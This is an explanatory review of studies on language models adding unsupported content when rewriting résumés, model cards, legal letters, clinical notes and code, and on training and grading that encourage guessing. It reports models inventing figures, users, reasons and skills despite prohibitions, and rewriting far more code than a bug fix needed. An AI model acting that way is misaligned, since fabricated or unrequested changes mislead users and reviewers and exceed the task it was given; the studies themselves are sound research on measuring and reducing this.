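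The reviewing model is supposed to catch what the programs miss. It receives the original résumé, the rewritten one and the advertisement, and checks whether content was removed, whether the new résumé matches the advertisement well and whether its ranking is likely to improve, but not whether content was invented. A false claim to know Microsoft's cloud would improve the match with an advertisement that lists that skill, so this reviewer could approve the errors the other defences are meant to stop.

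### Tracking where each claim came from

Another way to control additions is to record the source of each passage and restrict where unsourced text can go. *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (Abhinav, 2026) describes such a system, which keeps a candidate's old résumés and career records in a searchable database called a career vault. For each job advertisement, the system retrieves relevant passages, labels them with their source, and has GPT-4o write the new résumé from them.

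The system gives each retrieved passage a score:

confidence = 0.6 × semantic similarity + 0.4 × word overlap with the advertisement

By default, the system discards passages that score below 0.75. A passage with a semantic similarity of 0.9 and a word overlap of 0.5 scores 0.74, so it is discarded. Despite its name, this score measures how well a passage fits the advertisement, not whether it is true. A true passage about the wrong field can still pass the threshold. For two research positions that required genomics or neuroscience tools, the vault contained nothing relevant, and the system retrieved passages with only superficial similarities.

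When the vault contains too little material, the system can prompt a language model to write new text, forbidding it to invent employers, roles or performance metrics. The system can also fill in templates with terms from the job advertisement. Neither kind of text can go into the entry for a real employer. The candidate can inspect it separately, but the system leaves it out of the finished résumé. A program enforces this restriction, so even if the model invents an achievement, that achievement stays out of the candidate's work history.

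Abhinav tested the system on one candidate and nine advertisements, with the vault on and off, and saw no invented company names in the 18 runs. The paper presents this as an observation, not a validated result. It doesn't measure whether the source labels were accurate, and it doesn't count invented skills or figures.

The labels have two weak points. GPT-4o rewrites the passages after the system retrieves them, so a passage with a genuine source can still pick up an unsupported detail. The vault also stores text that the system generated in earlier sessions. Because employer entries accept text from the vault, a claim invented for one application could reappear in the next as if it were part of the candidate's record. Abhinav describes the stored text as vetted, but the review stages in the paper are automatic.

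### Prohibitions in three hiring studies

Researchers who study how language models screen job applicants often need two résumés with the same qualifications but different wording. If the model that rewrites one of them also adds a skill, the comparison fails, because a screening model may then prefer that résumé for the added skill rather than the wording. These researchers therefore have a strong motive to write instructions that effectively stop the model from adding qualifications.

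*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise the better-qualified candidate and treat equal candidates equally. It uses pairs of résumés that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and reworded. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tests whether decisions change when the same evidence is presented differently. Each of its 102 invented candidates has five versions of a résumé, one of them with "AI polish". *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines whether models favour their own writing. In one experiment, nine models revised the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés written by people.

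| Study | What the model was not to do | How the researchers checked | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castleman and colleagues | Add or remove qualifications, beyond rephrasing and reordering | They read 26 reworded pairs and 54 pairs with deliberate differences | Four pairs, of unstated kind |
| Chen and Xiao | Introduce new skills (exact wording not given) | A program checked all 510 versions | Five versions, of unstated kind |
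| Xu and colleagues | Add skills, roles, achievements or responsibilities; remove information; change titles, companies, dates or numbers; exaggerate seniority, scope or impact | No check for additions reported | None stated |

Castleman and colleagues removed four of the pairs they read, or 5%, as failures. The one example they give is a pair in which a deliberate change of skills appeared only in the summary, so it's possible that none of the four involved an unwanted addition to a reworded résumé.

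One of their printed examples does contain an unsupported figure. The prompt for this example told the model to add two qualifications, a technical degree and experience with automation and AI tools, and no others. The base résumé describes a product manager who oversaw translation vendors. In the new version, the manager worked with those vendors to introduce AI tools, "reducing turnaround times by 15%." The model had to write something about AI tools, but it didn't have to include a figure. The prompt only prohibited other qualifications, and a performance figure arguably isn't one, so the model may have followed the prompt exactly.

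Chen and Xiao used a program to check every version, but only for a limited set of problems. A version passes if it keeps the required facts, adds no unsupported skill from the list for that occupation, and doesn't reveal how strong the researchers intended the candidate to be. A version with an invented figure, or an invented skill that isn't on the list, would pass. The failure rate of about 1% is for all five presentations combined, including the original layout and a simulation of badly extracted text. If all five failures were AI-polished versions, the failure rate for AI polishing would be about 5%.

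Xu and colleagues' prohibitions are the most detailed of the three, and their paper prints one summary with all nine models' revisions. The applicant had over 20 years of customer service experience and was "motivated to maintain customer satisfaction". All nine models kept the 20 years, but four changed "maintain" to "enhance", a slightly stronger claim. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, added experience of "driving business growth" and a record of exceeding expectations. The original mentions neither, and the prompt had forbidden new achievements and exaggerated impact.

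In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues had the models write a new summary from the rest of the résumé instead of revising the old one. The prompt contains no rule against additions. The researchers replaced only the summary and left the work history, skills and education unchanged, because a model that edited those sections might introduce false information.

Additions to the summaries could still distort the results. The screening models saw only the two summaries and had to choose the stronger candidate. If a revision claims business growth and the original doesn't, a model may choose the revision because of that claim rather than because it prefers its own style. Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, but none of those measures would reliably detect one extra achievement. Additions are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since Llama-3.2-1B,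 which added the most in the printed example, slightly preferred the human originals after these adjustments. But without a count of additions across the 2,245 summaries, nobody can tell how much of the preference they explain.

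## Templates with missing information

A template may have headings for information that the original document doesn't contain. A model moving the document into the template has to either leave those headings empty or fill them using inference or its general knowledge. In the résumé experiments, by contrast, the model could borrow material from the job advertisement.

When information for a template was missing, one study told the model to mark the gap, and another had it ask the user for the missing facts.

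### Model cards in a standard template

A model card describes an AI model, including its training data, intended uses and limitations. Developers write these cards in many formats, which makes models hard to compare. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents MCTidy, a tool that moves a card's content into a standard template using Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a model from early 2025. The researchers tested it on 48 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each card had at least 1,000 words and came from a different organisation.

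Under the prompt, the model must move the existing content "without altering or adding any new content", and write "Not available." under any heading for which the card has no content. Content that fits under none of the headings goes into a final section called "Additional Information".

To find additions, the researchers had GPT-4o mini break each original card into a checklist of single statements. Two of them corrected the checklists over three rounds. The median checklist had 69 items. One researcher then compared each reorganised card with its checklist, removed anything that wasn't on the list, and corrected anything the model had misinterpreted. The published counts combine the removals and corrections, so they include corruption as well as unsupported additions.

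The researcher found such faults in 147 sections and subsections. The paper gives this as 10.2% of 1,440, but its table lists 32 headings, which would make 1,536 across 48 cards and lower the share to 9.6%. Toma and colleagues call the faults rare, and they affected little of the text. In the median card, the edit distance between the model's version and the corrected one was about 1% of the card's length. But despite the prohibition, only 11 of the 48 cards needed no correction.

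### What the model wrote

Two headings, "Primary intended users" and "Ethical Considerations", had faults in 15 cards each. Under the first, the model nearly always added users. It often wrote lists such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" when the card mentioned only a few of these groups or none.

Under "Ethical Considerations", the model mostly made a different mistake. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of what the section should contain. A reader would probably recognise this as leftover instructions, so it is less likely to mislead than an invented claim. The model added general statements about safety to other cards, including broad claims in the DeepSeek-V2-Chat card about safety practices that the original didn't document.

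The template also has headings for why the developers chose their training and evaluation data. The language model made up reasons under these headings, and the researchers think it inferred them from details such as the AI model's size or architecture. It also added explanations that began "This implies" or "This suggests" under various headings.

The model also mishandled pointers such as "below" or "the following". It sometimes kept a pointer to a section of the original card that no longer existed in the new one, or sent the reader to the wrong section. Keeping a pointer adds nothing to the text, but the pointer becomes false because the document around it has changed. A claim-by-claim comparison could miss this error because the same sentence appears in the source. A program could catch many of these errors by checking each pointer against the new headings.

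### Whether the empty headings attracted additions

If every gap invited invention, the headings that were most often empty should have had the most faults. The paper's counts show otherwise:

| Heading | Cards with nothing under it (of 48) | Cards with a fault under it (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 1 |
| Intersectional results | 44 | 2 |
| Preprocessing of evaluation data | 36 | 2 |
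| Motivation for evaluation data | 29 | 7 |
| Motivation for training data | 17 | 8 |
| Primary intended users | 14 | 15 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Developer of the model | 1 | 8 |

A decision threshold is the score at which a model's output counts as a "yes". Intersectional results show how well a model performs for combinations of groups, such as older women. Few cards included either, and the model almost always left these headings marked.

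Across all the headings, a third of the sections were empty. The paper doesn't report whether this count comes from before or after the researcher removed the invented text. Either way, the model would have left more than three quarters of the gaps marked, even if as many of the faults as possible had filled gaps.

The type of information seems to matter more than how often it is missing. The model would have to make up a specific number for a decision threshold, but it can fill in likely users of a language model from almost any description of one. Some faults also occurred where the information wasn't missing. Nearly every card named the developer, but eight cards had faults under that heading.

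The same paper tests a second tool, MCGenie, which writes a model card from the files in the model's repository. It prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to use only those files and to write "Insufficient information" where they don't contain enough. For the 26 models that had a research paper among their files, the researchers also generated cards without the paper. MCGenie marked the motivation for the training data as missing in all 26 of these cards, compared with 21 of the 48 cards generated from every available file. It marked the model's date as missing in 23 of the 26, compared with 14 of the 48.

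Removing facts produced many more marked gaps. It may also have produced inventions that went undetected, because the researchers measured only how similar the new cards were to the old ones and how many sections were empty. Six of the 26 cards still named intended users, and all 26 still described intended uses. The remaining files may have supported these statements, but the researchers didn't check.

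### Asking the user for the missing facts

Legal aid organisations have long used document automation, in which a program asks the user questions and inserts the answers into a form. These programs are less helpful when the user has to write a longer passage, such as an account of what happened. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could find what was missing from such a text, ask for it and write a corrected version. The tests used a November 2024 version of the model at temperature 0.

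They invented three scenarios: a tenant's letter about a problem in an apartment, a contract of sale, and an employment contract based on a template. For each, they wrote five flawed drafts, most of which lacked required information. The process went as follows:

1. The model received the requirements and a draft. The prompt told it to return "a list of flaws and questions to ask the user to fix these flaws" and not to ask for anything outside the requirements.
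2. The researchers answered the questions as if they were the user.
3. The model received the requirements, the draft and the answers, with an instruction to "create a new document that is correct, i.e. directly corresponds to the instructions."

The final prompt doesn't forbid new facts or tell the model how to mark anything still missing.

The questions covered all the missing information in 14 of the 15 drafts. The corrected text met the requirements for all five letters, four of the five contracts of sale, and one of the five employment contracts. The researchers found no hallucinations in any of the 15.

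The researchers counted only entirely new facts, not details that follow directly from a stated fact, and they acknowledge that this definition is generous. One tenant had written that a leak ruined their computer. The model's letter described the computer as "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities" and claimed financial loss and significant inconvenience. A ruined computer does imply some loss, but nothing in the tenant's statement suggests that they used it for work. The mention of professional use is an unsupported addition that could matter in a claim for compensation.

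The contract of sale printed in the paper also contains an unsupported addition. In the draft, the seller is selling a car to Reed Thomas, who will pick it up on December 20, 2024. The requirements include the date of sale, which may differ from the pickup date. The model's questions covered the car, the price, liability for defects and the seller's name, but not the date of sale. It used all four answers correctly, but it also wrote that the sale would take place on December 20 and that the parties had entered into the contract on that day. Lauritsen and Westermann mention that the model failed to distinguish the two dates in one case, but they still scored all five contracts as free of hallucinations.

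Asking questions also led the model to over-edit. The employment template had five slots to fill, and the rest of its wording was supposed to stay fixed. The model asked about some of the fixed details, such as the start date and the number of seminar days, and then changed the fixed text to match the answers. These changes weren't unsupported, because the user had supplied the information. An ordinary program that inserted the answers into the slots would have left the rest of the text unchanged.

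The prompt included an instruction to ask questions, which models may need. In a test of Chinese legal consultations, *LexPilot* (2026) notes that models may skip clarification and go straight to predicting a verdict, so its prompt requires a question.

### The comparison that both studies lack

MCTidy's cards contained many additions, while the legal study counted none in its documents. This difference doesn't show that asking for facts works better than marking gaps, because the studies used different models and the 15 short legal drafts offered fewer opportunities for error than the 48 long cards. The studies also counted additions differently. Under the legal study's definition, some of MCTidy's faults, such as a motive inferred from a model's size, might have counted as details that follow from a stated fact.

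Neither study included the control condition needed to show that its method reduced unsupported additions. Lauritsen and Westermann did not have the model write the final document without the answers. Toma and colleagues did not test the model without the instruction to write "Not available", nor did they supply the missing information to see whether the additions stopped.

The closest test of both ideas comes from question answering. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admission. Each part was covered in some versions of the text and missing from others, so the results show how the models answered with and without the same fact.

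Without instructions about gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the missing parts and 25% of the covered ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 90% and 26%. A stronger judge model found unsupported claims in more of the covered parts (56% for Haiku and 41% for Llama), but these shares were still lower than for the missing parts (85% and 93%).

Mohammadi then told the models to answer only from the reference text and to point out any part of the template that the text didn't cover. Unsupported claims about missing parts fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama, or 2% and 9% by the stronger judge's scoring. But Llama then failed to answer 7% of the parts that the text did cover. Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, a model corrupted a fact it had been given by changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5".

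### When a form requires an answer

A template can also make an honest answer impossible. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models the same inputs and questions in three formats: free text, a form that accepted "insufficient evidence", and a form with required fields and no such option. In one set of inputs, a social media post came with the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, and the models had to describe how people had reacted. The table shows how often they invented a reaction:

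| Model | Free text | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku never invented a reaction on the last form and Opus rarely did, mainly because they refused to fill it in. GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that the format can cause invention, since it almost never invented a reaction until the form left it no alternative. The option to mark a gap worked well for GPT-5.5 and Opus, but Sonnet and the open-weight models seldom used it, perhaps because their training had rewarded answering over admitting ignorance. Telling models not to infer people's feelings was not a reliable substitute for that option. In a small test with ten trials per model,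 the instruction made no difference to four of six models when the fields were required.

A second set of inputs was customer support tickets, with or without a transcript of the call. When the transcript was included, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly. Without it, GPT-5.5 still chose a mood for the customer from a fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation and instead wrote in the free-text field that no quote was available. The headings in a document template are more like this free-text field than the fixed list, so the rates for required fields probably overstate the risk when a model reorganises a document.

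These two experiments support the view that missing information leads models to invent details, and that supplying the missing fact prevents much of this. Allowing a model to leave a gap also helps, but only if the model does so. Both experiments used short, artificial inputs and neither involved editing, so they make the same explanation plausible for MCTidy and the legal documents but don't establish it.

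### Questions that lead to unnecessary rewrites

Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, had a model draft clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, ask up to five questions and update the draft after each answer. Unlike the legal study, this one included a condition with no questions. When the transcripts had vague phrases such as "same as last time" in place of some explicit facts, the questions raised the completeness of the notes from 67.7% to 74.0%. The study didn't count invented details, and the same model wrote the notes, asked the questions, answered them with access to the reference note, and judged the results.

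In real consultations, about 9% of the questions lowered the score of the note or the billing codes, which the system produced in the same way. In 40% of these cases, the model rewrote the text even though the answer contained no new information. Cohen and colleagues recommend leaving the draft unchanged after such an answer.

For measurements, leaving the model out entirely may be safer. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for nurses in Taiwan. During early testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that wasn't in the patient's record. The developers told it not to introduce new values and required nurses to check every note, but they considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so the tool now displays vital signs directly from the record.

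## Code repair with and without an instruction to preserve the original

The essay experiments did not show whether the models would have changed less if asked to preserve the draft. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) tested this with code in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They asked models to repair short Python functions containing bugs, with and without one extra clause about keeping the original. Code suits this comparison because researchers can run the repaired function to see whether it works and, if they inserted the bug themselves, they know the smallest change that removes it.

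### The bugs and the two requests

The 400 functions come from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with correct solutions and tests. Zhu and colleagues put one bug into 232 of the solutions and two into the other 168. They chose the bugs from a fixed list of small changes, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, making a loop run one step too far or reversing the order of a sort. They kept a function only if the change made it fail its tests.

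The functions average about ten lines. The smallest repair changes a single token in half of them and never affects more than two lines. Tokens here are units of Python, such as a name, an operator or a bracket, rather than the pieces of words that a language model generates.

Each prompt described what the function should do, included the faulty version, and prohibited changes to the function's signature (its name and inputs), default values or built-in description. The generic prompt ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other prompt continued the last sentence with "but keep as much of the original code as possible."

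The word "complete" is an odd choice because the functions had no missing parts. It may have encouraged models to add code, which would make over-editing look more common than it is when people simply ask for a fix. Both requests contain the word, so it can't explain the difference between their results.

### Excess edit distance

A repair has to change something, so Zhu and colleagues subtract the size of the known repair from the size of the model's:

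excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the faulty function, G is the known repair and M is the model's repair. d is the edit distance between two functions in tokens, divided by the number of tokens in the longer one. Comments and formatting don't count.

Here is a constructed example. A function should return every price up to and including a limit, but its only line leaves out prices equal to the limit:

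```
return [p for p in prices if p < limit]
```

The line has 12 tokens, and the smallest repair replaces `<` with `<=`, so d(G, C) is 1/12, or 0.083. Suppose a model makes that repair and also adds a check for an empty list:

```
if not prices:
    return []
return [p for p in prices if p <= limit]
```

This version has 19 tokens. It differs from the faulty one by one substitution and seven insertions, so d(M, C) is 8/19, or 0.421. The excess edit distance is 0.421 − 0.083 = 0.338. The check is redundant, because the original line already returns an empty list when there are no prices.

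The same check would score only about 0.06 in a function of 110 tokens, the average length in the experiment. The score therefore measures the proportion of the function that changed rather than the amount of code the model added.

A second measure, added cognitive complexity, rises when a repair has more branches and nesting than the known repair. Both measures cover only repairs that pass the tests.

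Zhu and colleagues also checked the measures against human judgment. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had produced them. Most of the developers found the repair with the lower excess edit distance easier to review in 94.8% of the decided cases, and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Complexity matched their choices only about 70% of the time. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17, and couldn't decide about the other four. A high score usually means over-editing, but some good repairs also score high because they differ from the known one.

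### The effect of one clause

Zhu and colleagues tested both requests in 50 model settings. Many models appear twice, once with and once without reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before answering.

The preservation instruction reduced the average excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131, and the distance fell in every setting. For a function of average length, this is roughly a drop from 27 unnecessary tokens to 17, if the model makes the known repair and otherwise only inserts code. Added complexity fell by 26.6%.

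The share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 81.49% to 83.74%, or about nine more working functions out of 400. It rose in 40 of the 50 settings. A smaller edit probably has fewer chances to break something. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), another study of bug repair, supports this explanation. It examined failed repairs that contained some correct edits, and in 39.2% of them the model had fixed every original bug but introduced a new error.

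The exact wording of the instruction isn't essential, but stricter wording produced smaller edits from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model:

| Instruction to Qwen3-14B | Repairs that passed | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Generic request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
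| Change no more than three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit kept edits smallest, but these tasks suited it unusually well because no known repair affected more than two lines. A user with an unfamiliar bug can't know which limit is safe.

### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

One function had an off-by-one error that changing a single line would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both the one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version passed the function's five tests.

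The one-line fix restores the function to the collection's own solution, which never had the extra code. This suggests the extra code was useless, though passing the five tests doesn't prove it, because they can't cover every input. Zhu and colleagues gave the same faulty function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, and newer models didn't always insert fewer lines than the ones they replaced.

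To find out what models typically add, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 working repairs with an excess edit distance of at least 0.5. Five models had produced the repairs, and each repair could have several labels:

| Kind of change | Share of the 530 repairs |
|---|---|
| Broad input checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| A rewrite of how the function processes its data | 63.2% |
| Different outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
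| Extra features, such as plots | 23.6% |
| Backup resources or built-in data | 3.2% |

Five models, including GPT-5.5, labelled a separate sample and mostly agreed with each other, though less so about changed outputs.

The difficulty of a bug does not fully explain over-editing. Models changed the most code when the bug was in a slice, the notation that selects part of a list, yet they repaired 87.4% of those bugs, a higher rate than for any other kind that Zhu and colleagues list as prone to over-editing. The researchers argue that a small error of this sort can look like a sign of a larger problem, such as a missing check, so the model treats the surrounding code as possibly faulty too.

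### Extra code and unsupported claims

Some of these changes resemble the faults in edited prose. In one repair, GPT-5.5 gave a word-counting function a fallback list of common words that the user hadn't supplied, which comes close to an unsupported addition. In another, a function was supposed to write measurements of processor use to a file, one record per line, but GPT-5.5 made it write them all as a single list. This is more like corruption, because a program that reads the file line by line could fail. The tests didn't catch it.

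Most extra code doesn't assert anything, though. A redundant check for an empty list wastes a reviewer's time, but it doesn't mislead anyone the way an invented 40% rise in attendance does. The experiment measures how much models add and change, and a model that makes small edits could still invent a figure in one of them.

The instruction also specifies what to keep without naming anything to avoid. GPT-5.4's repair deleted only five lines, so most of its excess was new code, which an instruction to keep the original doesn't literally forbid. Similarly, an editor could keep every word of a paragraph and still insert "by 40%". Models seem to interpret the instruction more broadly, as a request for a smaller edit, so it may reduce additions in prose too. The results here can't show whether a prohibition that names the unwanted item would work.

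Researchers can detect a wrong code repair by running tests, but they can't run a paragraph to check whether it still means what the writer intended. A request to "improve the wording" also has many acceptable results and no smallest correct one, so researchers have no baseline to subtract from the model's edit distance. Models may also handle code better, since long chains of edits damage Python files less than other documents.

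### Differences between models

The choice of model made a larger difference than the preservation instruction. "High" in the table means that the model used its highest reasoning setting:

| Setting | Excess, generic request | Excess, with preservation instruction | Passed, generic request | Passed, with preservation instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
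| Grok 4.3 High | 0.097 | 0.048 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 High | 0.265 | 0.218 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 235B 2507, no reasoning | 0.304 | 0.296 | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 High | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |

The instruction nearly halved GPT-5.5's excess edit distance, but it was still more than twice Opus 4.7's distance without the instruction. Opus 4.7's distance barely changed, perhaps because its edits were already small. The starting distance alone doesn't determine how much a model improves, since Grok 4.3 started low and still halved its distance, while Qwen3 235B started high and hardly changed.

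*Precise Debugging Benchmark* uses a different measure but ranks Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the same order. It instructs every model to make minimal edits and measures precision, which is roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed. On bugs spanning several lines, Opus 4.7 reached 77.8% and GPT-5.5 reached 60.9%, although more of GPT-5.5's repairs passed the tests. An earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex, scored 39.7% on single-line bugs. In a smaller test without the instruction, its precision fell below 20%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 40 percentage points. The paper concludes that such instructions are necessary but not sufficient.

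A model that makes small edits when fixing a local bug may not be as restrained in other tasks. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), models were repeatedly asked to refactor already optimised code (reorganise it without changing what it does). On one set of programs, GPT models returned to a region they had already edited in 22.9% to 25.5% of cases, compared with 3.74% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus spread its unnecessary changes over more of the code.

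Reasoning had mixed effects in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which compared the same models with and without it, using only the functions that both versions repaired. Under the generic request, reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most models, but it slightly increased them for Opus 4.7 and added a lot of complexity to GPT-5.5's repairs. Under the preservation instruction, it reduced both excess edits and added complexity for Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but increased both for DeepSeek V3.2. A model can use the extra text to find the exact bug or to come up with more things to check.

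Among Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally repaired more functions but didn't consistently make smaller edits. Excess edit distance rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The smallest models' scores are hard to interpret because they cover only the few bugs those models fixed.

### Whole projects

In a large project, a longer patch may contain work the user wants. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, including the more recent GPT-6 Astra. The models worked as agents, which can search a project's files and run its tests. To find unnecessary code, the researchers undid each block of changes separately and ran the tests again.

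On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61% of what Goel and colleagues classed as extra edits were changes to tests, and 13% were changes to documentation. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a model's patch could be removed with the tests still passing, compared with about 14% in developers' patches. Under a stricter check that also compared how the code behaved, models' patches had the larger share of removable blocks. On a second collection with larger tasks, most of the extra edits were code.

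Patch size is therefore a poorer measure of over-editing in a whole project than in a ten-line function with a known repair. The benefit of telling a model to preserve the original code may not extend to whole projects. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research on such projects in which asking for minimal patches barely helped.

### Training a model to make smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, to make small edits. They used 4,141 functions with one to ten bugs each, then tested the model on the kinds of bug it had seen in training and on 20 kinds from a separate list, such as swapping `any` with `all`.

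They compared four training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the known repair. A variant trained it on the smallest working repairs from its own attempts. Preference training taught the model to favour its smallest working repair over its largest. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted 16 repairs of each function, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

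A failed attempt scored −0.2. A working repair scored 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, so it scored lower than a failed attempt if the excess was above 0.3. For example, an excess of 0.35 gave −0.25.

| Training method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, known repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, model's own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
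| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

After supervised fine-tuning on the known repairs, the model fixed almost all of the familiar bugs but failed on more than half of the new ones. It had overfitted, meaning that it learned patterns specific to its training examples. Every training answer reversed changes from the same list of 14 kinds, so the model could succeed by recognising and reversing them without working out what the function should do. The new bugs weren't even all new, since both lists include swapping `min` with `max`. The very low excess was measured only on the bugs that the model fixed. Its general coding ability also declined. Before the fine-tuning, it scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems.

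Reinforcement learning produced much smaller edits than the other two methods that worked on new bugs, and it didn't reduce the general coding score. In a version of the experiment with one bug per function, it cut excess edit distance from 0.089 in the untrained model to 0.024, while the share of working repairs stayed at about 75%. When Zhu and colleagues left out the penalty for large edits in the main experiment and rewarded only correctness, the average excess was 0.189 instead of 0.050. Training that rewards a model only for passing tests doesn't penalize needless changes to working code, which may be one cause of over-editing.

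Training only on artificial bugs in Python also led to smaller edits on real Java bugs. The 4-billion-parameter model's average repair shrank from 51.9 changed tokens to 35.3, but it fixed only about 7% of the bugs both before and after training. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues have a model generate faulty programs for training, then use a similar reward for small, correct repairs.

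In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a strict prompt. Their tasks required changes to Rust functions that various models had written. In the strict prompt, they told Olmo3 7B, a small open-weight model, to change only what the edit required and listed things to leave alone, such as variable names and control flow. They scored each edit from 0 to 1, where 0 was the smallest edit that any of seven editors made on the task and 1 was the largest. Depending on which model had written the original code, Olmo's average score was 0.45 to 0.54 without the strict prompt, 0.49 to 0.53 with it, and 0.15 to 0.24 after reinforcement learning.

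The strict prompt failed with Olmo, but Zhu and colleagues' instruction helped other models, including small Qwen models, so model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Olmo's tasks were harder because it had to add new behaviour rather than reverse a small bug. Without the strict prompt, its edits passed all the tests in fewer than a quarter of cases. An instruction to make only necessary changes may not help a model that can't tell which changes are necessary.

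The trained version of Olmo passed more tests on other models' code, but it returned about 20% of the functions unchanged. When a task involved renaming something, it often missed some of the places that needed the change.

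## Why prohibitions fail

Prohibitions worked unevenly in the experiments described so far. Rules in the prompt removed every error that the résumé programs could detect. But 37 of MCTidy's 48 model cards needed corrections despite an instruction to add nothing, and a strict prompt barely changed Olmo's code edits. A prohibition can fail because training has given the model a strong tendency to add content, because the instruction is too weak to counter it, or both.

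### Grading that rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep inventing facts partly because developers grade them on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing scores better however unsure the model is.

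Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions, an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

Penalising errors changes the best policy. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is then

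p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs three points. Answering with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better to abstain.

Grading explains why guessing persists, but the guesses come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. A model can learn spelling because its patterns recur constantly, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A town library's attendance is even harder to predict because it may not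 appear in the training text at all. But the model has seen many sentences in which attendance rises by some percentage, so it can easily write one.

In a later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the scoring argument to a practical test. They gave four models 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the paper's scores by subtraction:

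| Model | Correct, no safeguard | Correct, safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
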